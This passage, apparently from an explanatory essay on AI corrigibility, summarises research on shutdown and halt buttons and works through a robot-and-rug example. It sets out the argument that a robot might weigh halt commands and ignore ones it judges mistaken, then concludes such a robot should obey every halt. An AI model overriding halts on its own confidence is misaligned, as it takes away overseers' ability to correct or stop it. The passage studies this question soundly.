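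An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports separating obedience from the task. According to its theorem, no single reward that an agent adds up over time can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every situation of a broad class. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for violating a safety reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports a similar separation, in which preferences about shutting down and preferences about the task are independent of each other.

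The argument for weighing halts is that people sometimes press buttons by mistake. Milli and colleagues point out that a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. A robot that obeys every halt loses something by obeying the mistaken ones, and loses more when its supervisor is less reliable. Weighing halts also gives the robot an incentive to seek supervision while it is uncertain, which a rule imposed from outside does not. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes another way to get this behaviour, in which an agent learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask, so its deference doesn't depend only on uncertainty.

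If "mild" is true, the robot loses 0.24 per approach to the rug by deferring to a supervisor with β = 1. If "severe" is true, it loses 1.76 by not deferring. A robot that stops deferring therefore risks about seven times what it stands to gain, which is worthwhile only if its confidence is well founded. Unmodelled optimism, inattention and missing features can all produce unjustified confidence, and the robot can't detect them using the same model. Until a designer has independent evidence that the model is right, this robot should obey every halt. For the toddler in the car, it is better to decide in advance who may press the button.

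The robot can obey a halt even if it thinks the halt was a mistake. On the third trip, it can stop at the edge and still conclude that the press was probably a mistake, with its belief in "severe" at 0.119. It then has reason to approach the rug again the next day and give the supervisor another chance to stop it. If she does, its belief rises to 0.5, and one more halt raises it to 0.881.
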